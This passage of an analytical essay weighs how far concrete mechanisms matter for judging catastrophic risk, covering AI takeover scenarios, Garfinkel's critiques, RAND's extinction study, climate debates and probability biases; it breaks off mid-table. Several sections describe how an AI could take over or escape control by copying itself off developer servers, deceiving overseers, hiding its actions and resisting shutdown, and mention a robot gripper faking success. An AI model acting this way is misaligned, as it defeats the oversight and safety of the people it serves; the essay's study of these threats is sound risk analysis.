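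Different plans can fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has five plans for a takeover, and all of them require it to copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. If the developer can reliably prevent this, all five plans fail, and so would a sixth that required the same step. The danger therefore depends less on the number of plans than on how many independent obstacles the AI faces and how many times it can fail before people shut it down.

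Kraus makes a similar point about the Sable story, in which an AI steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security might have stopped it at each step. Kraus also doubts that a company with an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would do no real safety testing.

Yudkowsky and Soares can give up the details of their Sable scenario without giving up their conclusion. But they also assert that humanity responds badly to shocks, and they need something like this to be true in every version of the scenario. Kraus objects that assessing this claim would take a book of its own. The argument that many routes lead to disaster is a good reply to someone who thinks refuting one story settles the matter. It is a much weaker reason for near certainty, because one good defence might block many routes.

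### Good futures without a blueprint

People can also argue in general terms about what to aim for. Holden Karnofsky, who later proposed nearcasting, argued in 2021 that detailed descriptions of an ideal society put readers off. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports asking several hundred people to rate utopias, some from existing books and some he wrote himself. All averaged below 4 on a 5-point scale.

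Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they have no conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe a world of people living in very different ways, and alien because they leave out much of what people value about their present lives. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and other interests. He agrees that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement for most people, but he still pictures fake smiles. It sounds even worse to him that the community raises children collectively and forbids people to thank each other.

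The utopia that did best in Karnofsky's survey was fairly abstract. It described everyone as free, rich and fulfilled, with little detail about how they would live. But Karnofsky thought such descriptions were hard to picture and therefore not very compelling.

People agreed much more about individual improvements. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that the absence of hunger, of violent conflict, and of discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. The survey was small and informal, and it measured how good the descriptions sounded, which may differ from how good the worlds would be. Karnofsky thinks people 1,000 years ago might have found a description of today's world horrible. He expects people to reach a good future through many separate improvements, without designing it first.

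In *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, proposes aiming for an intermediate society, which he calls viatopia, that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education. One version of viatopia would be the long reflection, a period of safety and debate about values that MacAskill and Ord had suggested earlier.

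A footnote in the newsletter version of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. A "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

If the best feasible outcome has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0, a society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60. That society counts as a viatopia, while a perfectly safe society that will stay at 40 forever does not. The definition therefore allows a high risk of extinction. However, MacAskill's provisional list of things a viatopia might need includes very low catastrophic risk, as well as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and ways of making decisions that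 let better ideas win over time.

MacAskill puts so much weight on steering because he believes the best future is a very narrow target (Brobin, 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*). A society that merely survives would probably miss it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he also described starting from a good future and reasoning backwards to the ways people could fail to reach it. This resembles the normative scenarios that planners write, except that MacAskill's concept of viatopia does not specify the final target.

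### Are these concepts too thin?

Ngo has complained that many concepts in long-term planning are "thin". In an online exchange, he argued that existential risk and longtermism have led to little substantive work outside AI takeover, where people had developed a richer set of connected ideas. He doubted that a question such as whether the future's values will be "locked in" was clear enough to have an answer. Even a well-defined concept can be useless, as when a personality test scores people precisely on scales that have little to do with how they think.

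Viatopia is clearly open to this objection. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* observed that people who solve one urgent problem after another would also want wealth, knowledge and peace. He asked for examples where aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions.

In an example suggested by MacAskill's essay, faster AI progress might cure diseases sooner, while slower progress might allow time for better security and cooperation. Someone who looks only at urgent problems might choose the cures, but someone aiming for viatopia would also ask whether going faster could permanently rule out better futures. Aiming for viatopia only helps her see what to consider. To decide, she needs to know roughly how many people would die because of a delay and how much safer it would make the transition, and she can't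 get either number from the concept.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* covers topics that people working on the most urgent problems could miss, including rights for AI systems, the governance of space, collective decision-making and the use of AI to help people deliberate. For example, the lack of a good rule for dividing up distant star systems will not harm anyone next year, so a person who works on the most urgent problem will probably never get to it. But agreeing on a rule beforehand might be very important if the first powerful group to arrive could keep everything permanently. The idea of viatopia helps by drawing attention to choices that are hard to reverse, although someone still has to work out the rule.

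Another researcher answered Ngo more generally, saying that you can explain the danger of AI takeover in ordinary words: AI will be much smarter than people and want different things. Technical work on preventing it, the researcher said, needs more precise concepts. The researcher also thought that being more than 90% confident of disaster would plausibly take a much deeper understanding, but that acting on the risk required far less confidence.

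Ngo didn't accept such a clean division between finding a problem and solving it. He thought the AI safety movement had significantly accelerated AI development, and that few people were trying to work out how to avoid similar mistakes. If he is right, people can identify a real danger and make it worse because they don't understand it well enough. This is a serious objection to going straight from a general argument to a large programme of action, but a weaker one to spending money on understanding the danger.

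### Which decisions need more detail

A general argument can settle whether a problem deserves serious study. This is close to Ord's point that longtermism mainly helps people choose what to work on. General arguments can also justify keeping an option open when waiting does little harm, or taking measures that would help in many kinds of disaster. For example, Sempere's doubts about AI forecasts made him favour bunkers more, because these could also protect people from risks nobody has identified.

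Someone choosing between work on human feedback and work on military AI can't decide from a general argument alone, because each addresses a different danger. A government also can't use a general argument to work out how many years it has, or whether securing biology laboratories would do more good than protecting AI companies from theft. For these decisions, somebody has to describe at least part of how the disaster would happen.

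Stopping AI development altogether depends less on a specific scenario than most proposals do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If the treaty worked, it would prevent every catastrophe that begins with building such a system, so its supporters don't need to know how one would unfold. They do need to be confident enough in the danger to justify giving up the benefits. They would also have to decide which research to forbid, how to catch a government that cheats, and what evidence would show that it is safe to start again.

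## The case for demanding a mechanism before believing in a risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, to start working on AI, but he found the arguments less convincing when he went back over them. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk to effective altruists in London, he said that nobody had yet published a decisive case for making AI a priority, and that much of the existing writing relied on vague concepts and toy examples. He wanted someone to explain how the harm would come about in a world that resembled the real one, though he didn't need a story with dates and numbers.

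Garfinkel accepted that AI would probably change the world enormously, but he didn't think this was reason enough to work on it. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw how important industry would become could still have done very little to make the next two centuries go better. To influence the long-term future, people need to find something whose outcome isn't settled, that they can affect, and that will then stay the same for a long time. This challenges the general argument for working on AI, which is that because the change will be large, the opportunity to influence the future is large too.

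### What Garfinkel found missing

The best-known writing about AI accidents, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, tended to describe the same scenario. A single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its makers then give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and, against everyone's wishes, it seizes the world's resources to make them and cannot be stopped.

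Garfinkel, who isn't a technical researcher, doubted that real AI would develop this way. He saw no good reason to expect one system to leap so far ahead. In the story the AI becomes capable and then receives a goal, whereas developers at the time usually chose a goal or a way of giving feedback first, then trained the system to get better at it. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can write down exact rules for.

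He went further in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought people were right to be suspicious of a supposedly enormous risk that nobody could describe concretely, when anyone can describe a pandemic. He also criticized the argument that an AI will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous. Similarly, most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ has them all shut, yet manufacturers choose that one every time. To predict an AI's goals, we need to know how training selects them, which we can't learn by counting the possibilities.

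By then his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He compared the classic argument to a mathematical proof with gaps, which might still have a true conclusion. He wanted people to put a lot of effort into finding out whether the risk was real, but he was uncomfortable urging someone drawn to pandemic work to switch to AI. He still thought society spent far too little on AI safety, and said the field deserved at least five times the budget of *The Boss Baby*, an animated film.

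The economist Robin Hanson read one of Christiano's stories as a version of the principal-agent problem, which arises when you hire someone, such as a doctor or a mechanic, whose interests differ from yours. Hanson saw nothing in the economic research to suggest that hiring a smarter mechanic makes this problem worse. Christiano replied, but the exchange ended after a few short posts. Garfinkel thought somebody should go through the economics properly if people were going to treat Christiano's argument as a main reason for concern. He also wanted AI safety researchers to set out publicly their own reasons for worrying, many of which existed only in private documents.

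Garfinkel also expected evidence to turn up, because if AI improved gradually, developers should see small failures before large ones, including clumsy attempts at deception. In one early case, a robot gripper learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. If each attempt at deception has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that 50 independent attempts all go unnoticed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The calculation fails if AI systems learn to attempt deception only when they are very unlikely to be caught, though Garfinkel doubted they could become that good at it without practice.

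### What has changed since 2020

AI and the literature about it have changed since Garfinkel described them. General-purpose AI arrived through a long series of public releases, much as he expected, and it handles vague requests well. But developers now train a large model on an enormous amount of text before they shape its behaviour, which is closer to the sequence in the paperclip story than to the one he described. People have also written the kind of concrete descriptions he found missing, including *AI 2027*, although a reader can still find them implausible.

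The early failures have also occurred. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted in September that AI agents had recently acted on their own in harmful ways, much as people fear a rogue AI would. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Testers can measure progress on each of these, which makes the list more useful than a general statement that AI might become too powerful.

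Garfinkel hoped that developers who saw such failures would not carry on regardless. This now looks too optimistic. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The letter came before most of the warning signs, but Axios reports that investors are still pressing companies to build quickly.

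People who worry about AI have begun to ask one another for mechanisms. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki write that an argument for extinction has to explain how an AI-related hazard would have serious effects, how those effects would spread, why attempts to stop them would fail, and why people would then be unable to survive or rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can't realistically take them back. This route requires no disaster, so a sceptic who asks only how AI would kill everyone will miss it. They don't estimate how likely either route is. Their work makes it easier to see which steps need an argument, but most of those arguments have yet to be made.

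### "How exactly?"

Axios asked how exactly AI would kill everyone, and answered that people might use it as a weapon or lose control of it. This answer is too general for anyone who has to prepare. In some stories about AI, most people die in a pandemic, and in others they starve because machines have taken over the economy. Stores of protective equipment might save many lives in a pandemic but would not prevent starvation.

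People who keep asking "how exactly?" often accept that AI could be dangerous. They argue that some routes to disaster are easier than others, and that preparation should start with the easiest. A route that is implausible today might become plausible later, so someone should keep watching it.

The usual reply is that the details don't matter, as in the chess analogy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios. In its model of such a case, most of the safeguards apply before anyone builds a superintelligence. If no safeguard works after that, there is little reason to study what happens next.

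Sceptics argue that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone by choosing differently. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument as a series of checkpoints. For the catastrophe to happen, people would have to build the superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off.

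Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, manipulating people, making money and copying itself. This answer relies heavily on the definition of a superintelligence as something far better than humans at virtually everything. It would be more convincing if they explained how a particular system could keep its electricity supply while people were trying to cut it off. They see more hope in not building a superintelligence, but doubt that developers would recognize the danger in time or agree to stop.

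Sceptics also have to defend their own causal chains. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records one sceptical argument that AI can't maintain itself without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will arrive before this changes. If AI then caused civilization to collapse, it would stop working, and some people would survive. This argument is weakest on timing, because robots might improve sooner than expected, or an AI might wait until they had improved before doing anything hostile.

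### RAND looks for a route to extinction

In 2025 three RAND researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and one good scenario would refute it. They considered only the death of every human being, and asked whether AI could cause this, not whether it would try.

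RAND researchers examined three threats that many people already regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report's conclusion on each.

| Pathway | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
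| Deliberate extreme warming | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would be instrumental |

The main obstacle to causing human extinction is killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, after the society that kept it running had collapsed.

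RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The AI in the paperclip story has nothing against people, but it could still have the required objective. If it expected people to switch it off, it could adopt getting rid of them as a step towards making paperclips. RAND's analysis does rule out extinction by pure accident, at least by these three routes.

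Vermeer's article is more reassuring than the study. He writes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, although the team called the warming scenario a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis. He accepts that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits, and prefers measures, such as better pandemic monitoring, that also help against other dangers.

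In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

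The Observatory is right that control matters. Permanently losing control of its future would be an existential catastrophe for humanity even if everyone lived, and RAND's question excluded that outcome. But Rotterdam is a poor comparison, because the German army was already in the country and the occupation ended five years later. Someone still has to explain what would take control, as that army did, and why humanity would never regain it.

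RAND has also examined six ways in which AI might lead to a major war, a danger that Garfinkel had come to take more seriously than accidents. Its researchers thought that none of the six was likely to start a war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and nuclear deterrence still discourages attacks. Since this conclusion depends on specific restraints, people can watch for signs that they are weakening.

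### Climate change and the missing links

Scientists understand much better how greenhouse gases warm the planet than how an AI might take over, but they still disagree about whether the warming could lead to extinction.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, called this question dangerously underexplored. Luke Kemp, who had also co-written *Democratising Risk*, and his colleagues thought research had concentrated on warming of 1.5 and 2 °C because governments had chosen those targets, and because climate scientists try not to sound alarmist. They gave four reasons for concern:

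- Changes in climate contributed to the collapse of earlier societies and to mass extinctions.
- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- It could put many countries under strain at once, so that their systems fail together, as in the financial crisis of 2008.
- It could leave people unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

None of these is a complete chain leading to extinction, and the paper proposes research to find out whether one exists. John Halstead's report on climate change and longtermism, also from 2022, follows the proposed pathways and finds extinction very unlikely. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a pathway, who has to show how it would get from a disaster such as famine to extinction.

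In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but thought implausible ones already got too much attention. They found that about half of the scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent reports by the UN's climate panel were of the most extreme emissions pathways, which are now widely considered implausible. They also rejected a pathway used by Kemp and colleagues to project that 2 billion people could live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. That pathway assumes that the world keeps relying heavily on coal and has no climate policy.

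The two sides are close on the likely temperature. Kemp and colleagues thought the world was heading for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, and Burgess and colleagues gave 2.1 to 3.5 °C for a plausible high-emissions pathway. Kemp's team later conceded that the highest emissions were unlikely, but argued that the Earth could respond more strongly than expected. On this point, the review *Extinction of the human species* gives some support to both sides. The UN panel has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5 to 4 °C, which suggests that the worst outcomes are less likely. But thawing permafrost could still release methane and add to the warming.

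They disagree more about what warming would do to societies. Burgess and colleagues cite projections that warming would reduce world output in 2100 by 2 to 15%, with most countries still much richer than today. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answers that such economic models have well-known flaws, and that climate policy should work like insurance against catastrophe. An estimate of lost output is a poor guide to the chance of a war between nuclear powers, but anyone who thinks warming would cause such a war has to say which countries would fight and why.

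The reply also includes a calculation. Disaster could arise at any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each is 99% likely to turn out without a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The 99% is an illustration, and the 4.9% assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause extinction. But emissions can't kill everyone unless the Earth warms and societies fail to cope. If extinction required all five layers to go wrong, the same figures would give 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Kemp's team says that the layers affect one another. These interactions can't raise the 4.9% above 5%, because five 1% chances add up to at most 5%, but they would raise the one in 10 billion to 1% if the layers always failed together.

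Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggeration does damage. They say mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp's team replied that research on nuclear winter had helped disarmament campaigns, so an alarming scenario doesn't have to lead to oppression.

The overpopulation scare is also a problem for people who demand mechanisms. It had a clear mechanism, in which the population would grow faster than the food supply. But food production grew faster than forecasters expected, so people who relied on that mechanism reached a false conclusion.

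### When an unknown mechanism is evidence

The failure to find a mechanism counts against a risk only if someone has searched in a way that would probably have found it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new chemical is catastrophically dangerous. Researchers look for a mechanism and find nothing. If their search had an 80% chance of finding a real one, and no chance of a false alarm, your estimate should fall to

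(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If the search had only a 10% chance of finding a real mechanism, your estimate should barely move, from 10% to 9.1%.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show how a search can miss a real danger. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as a refrigerator coolant, and they seemed extremely safe because they don't burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realized that CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from the Sun. The earlier safety tests were good evidence that CFCs would not poison anyone in a kitchen, but they gave no evidence about the stratosphere because nobody had looked there.

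Even after 1974, scientists understood only part of the mechanism. By the early 1980s their models predicted that the world would lose a few per cent of its ozone over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds that form high above the poles.

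By this standard, RAND's result on nuclear war is fairly strong evidence, because researchers have studied the effects of nuclear weapons for decades and know roughly how many exist. Its result on AI as a whole is weaker evidence, because three people examined three pathways and could not include technology that nobody has invented. Some people also keep private their ideas about how AI could kill everyone because they consider them an information hazard, so a lack of published mechanisms is less reassuring.

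But "nobody has looked hard enough" can be used to defend any fear indefinitely, so anyone who argues this should say what kind of search would change their mind. For climate change, it could be a study of how crop failures in several regions would affect food exports and relations between nuclear powers. If good studies of this kind kept finding that the effects faded, the case that climate change could cause extinction would weaken.

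Governments can also act before anyone knows the whole mechanism. When they signed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review the limits as evidence came in. Three years later, with the cause established, they agreed to phase out these CFCs.

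## Whether detail makes people judge probability better or worse

An explanation of how a disaster would happen will probably describe either a chain of steps or a list of possible routes. People tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one route on a list will lead to disaster.

Suppose a plan needs ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded. Every step sounds safe, but the chance that the whole plan works is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Suppose instead that a disaster could happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 10% chance. Every route sounds unlikely, but the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

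Both figures change if the steps or routes share a cause. Suppose half of the teams that attempt the plan are very good and succeed at each step 99% of the time, while the other half succeed 81% of the time. A random team still has a 90% chance at the first step, but its chance of completing all ten is

(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 51%.

A team that has already succeeded several times is probably a good one. After nine successes, its chance of succeeding at the tenth step is about 96%, and still using 90% would ignore the evidence from those successes. As in the asteroid plan, the right number for each step is therefore its conditional probability, given success at the earlier steps.

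When a list gives several routes to disaster, a shared cause lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. If each of the five routes has a 10% chance, the chance of disaster is 50% when no two can happen together, but only 10% when they always happen together.

### Adding a cause to an outcome

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the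 invasion and suspension together.

This can't be right, because relations are suspended in every future in which both things happen. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, since a conjunction is a claim that several things all happen. They found smaller effects with other events. Students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

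A further experiment suggests that much of the error comes from the causal link between the details. Students read about Mr F., a random participant in a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the person over 55 was an unrelated participant, Mr G. Each detail was as probable as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and only 29% of students made the mistake.

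No individual forecaster in Istanbul broke a rule of probability, since each saw only one version of the question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007), which discusses the experiment, offered a kinder explanation, that the invasion may have been a likely cause of a suspension that the other group hadn't thought of. If so, the forecasters who read about Poland learned something, and the other group underestimated the chance of a suspension because they couldn't see what might lead to it.

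This may explain part of the result, but people also raise their estimates when they learn nothing new. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Everyone already knew that either man could win, but the students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Students who also had to explain the victory gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

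Carroll repeated the test by asking 93 students about the reigning college football champions. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. The effect is therefore less dependable than the election result suggests. Some evidence suggests that it extends to behaviour. In 1982, Larry Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

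The wording of a question strongly affects people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the combination, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 men. Some psychologists concluded that the fallacy was largely a misunderstanding of the word "probability". In 2001 Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran experiments together with a third researcher as arbiter. The effect persisted with some wordings and disappeared with others, and the two men still disagreed about what this meant.

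Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible, or set bounds on an estimate. But they warned that relying on them mainly to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". One reason was the conjunction fallacy. The other was that stories are biased towards a plan's success, because success follows a single sequence of likely steps, while failure could happen in many unlikely ways. A careful plan to keep AI under control is therefore likely to sound safer than it is.

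### Splitting an outcome into parts

Lists can distort judgement even without a story. In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, students estimated how likely various causes of death were for a random person. Those who estimated natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% as a whole and 53% in parts, so the separate estimates for all causes of death added up to 126%.

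People also underestimate the possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a category for all other problems. When the researchers removed several of the main branches, the share people assigned to "other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A reader who sees five routes to an AI catastrophe may therefore give each too much weight and give almost none to an unlisted sixth.

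Specialists make similar mistakes. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, including the secession of Quebec. The experts judged each future more likely as they considered more detailed versions of it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

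Tetlock had sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were better forecasters in general, but these scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more. They were good at seeing how a story could come true, so they gave too much credence to too many stories at once. This weakens the case for using scenarios to open closed minds, because the exercises distorted the judgments of the more open-minded experts more.

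### Two opposite warnings

Yudkowsky has warned his readers both against believing detailed stories and against using their detail to dismiss them.

*Burdensome Details* describes how added detail can make people judge probability worse. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funds for local governments than to support unwed mothers. People seem to have averaged the implausible claim about mothers with the cuts, which sounded like Reagan. Yudkowsky proposes adding up the "absurdity" of each claim instead, measured as the number of times you would have to halve certainty to reach its probability. If the cuts have a probability of 1 in 2 (one halving) and the support for mothers 1 in 16 (four halvings), the two together have a probability of 1 in 32 (five halvings).

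He also wants people to ask how the author knows each detail. In his example, a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. The futurist may have good reasons to expect an arms race but none to expect that China would be the country to refuse. If a reader accepts both because they belong to the same story, the evidence for the arms race makes China's refusal seem more likely, even though it has no bearing on that detail.

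One reader replied that most people who write such stories mean "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* makes the dangers of reckless science clear, and nobody expects its plot to come true. This is a fair defence of exploratory scenarios, though the reader admitted that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

The second warning concerns the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's figures he should have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky blames three common errors:

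- People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. If Trump had already won four times, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought.
- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the stages aren't necessary.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody will go above 80%, an event broken into ten stages can never get more than about 11%.

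*Multiple stage fallacy*, a short article on the idea, adds that a low estimate in August might still have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 75% in March is better evidence against Silver's method, because it doesn't depend on whether Trump went on to win.

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason this way, which seems too strong. His other example was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a future society revives people who had their bodies frozen. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would like to see how the method performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. Another participant quoted a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method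 all the time. But Kaufman had about 30 steps, and one commenter doubted that anyone could properly imagine each step after so many earlier ones had surprisingly succeeded.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by TFD, describes the opposite error. Suppose a disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%. A cautious person who never assigns less than 5% will put the total at 50% instead of 10%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum openly, and says people usually just state that there are many routes to disaster and let the reader overestimate the total.

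A recent dispute shows how hard it is to settle such accusations. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gave humanity five chances to avoid an AI catastrophe. He thought there was a 10% chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, a 70% chance that better methods do so if training fails, a 60% chance that people shut it down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The risk that remains is

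0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge and said that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms didn't think saying so was enough. He also objected to choosing a moderate probability for each stage when unsure. A 99% chance that humanity survives superintelligence may feel reasonable for any one year, but the same chance in each of the next 100 years implies a 63% chance of extinction.

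Harms is right that habitually picking reasonable-sounding numbers can produce almost any answer, but naming the fallacy doesn't show that a particular number is wrong. Checking the 70% figure means asking whether better methods would still work that often in a world where ordinary training had already failed, and that depends on why it failed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this type is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. He breaks the danger into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and estimates how likely it is that all six will be true by 2070. He gives the premises probabilities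 of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.

Carlsmith told readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. He named most of the problems that Yudkowsky describes, and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also felt that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

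Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability around 50%. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 1 in 64 (1.6%) for six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

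Eli Lifland used the same premises and got 30%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he complains that the premises lead readers to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will release one that would take over. A single careless developer could prevent that, so he thinks very high probabilities of failure might be justified, even though they feel overconfident.

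| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
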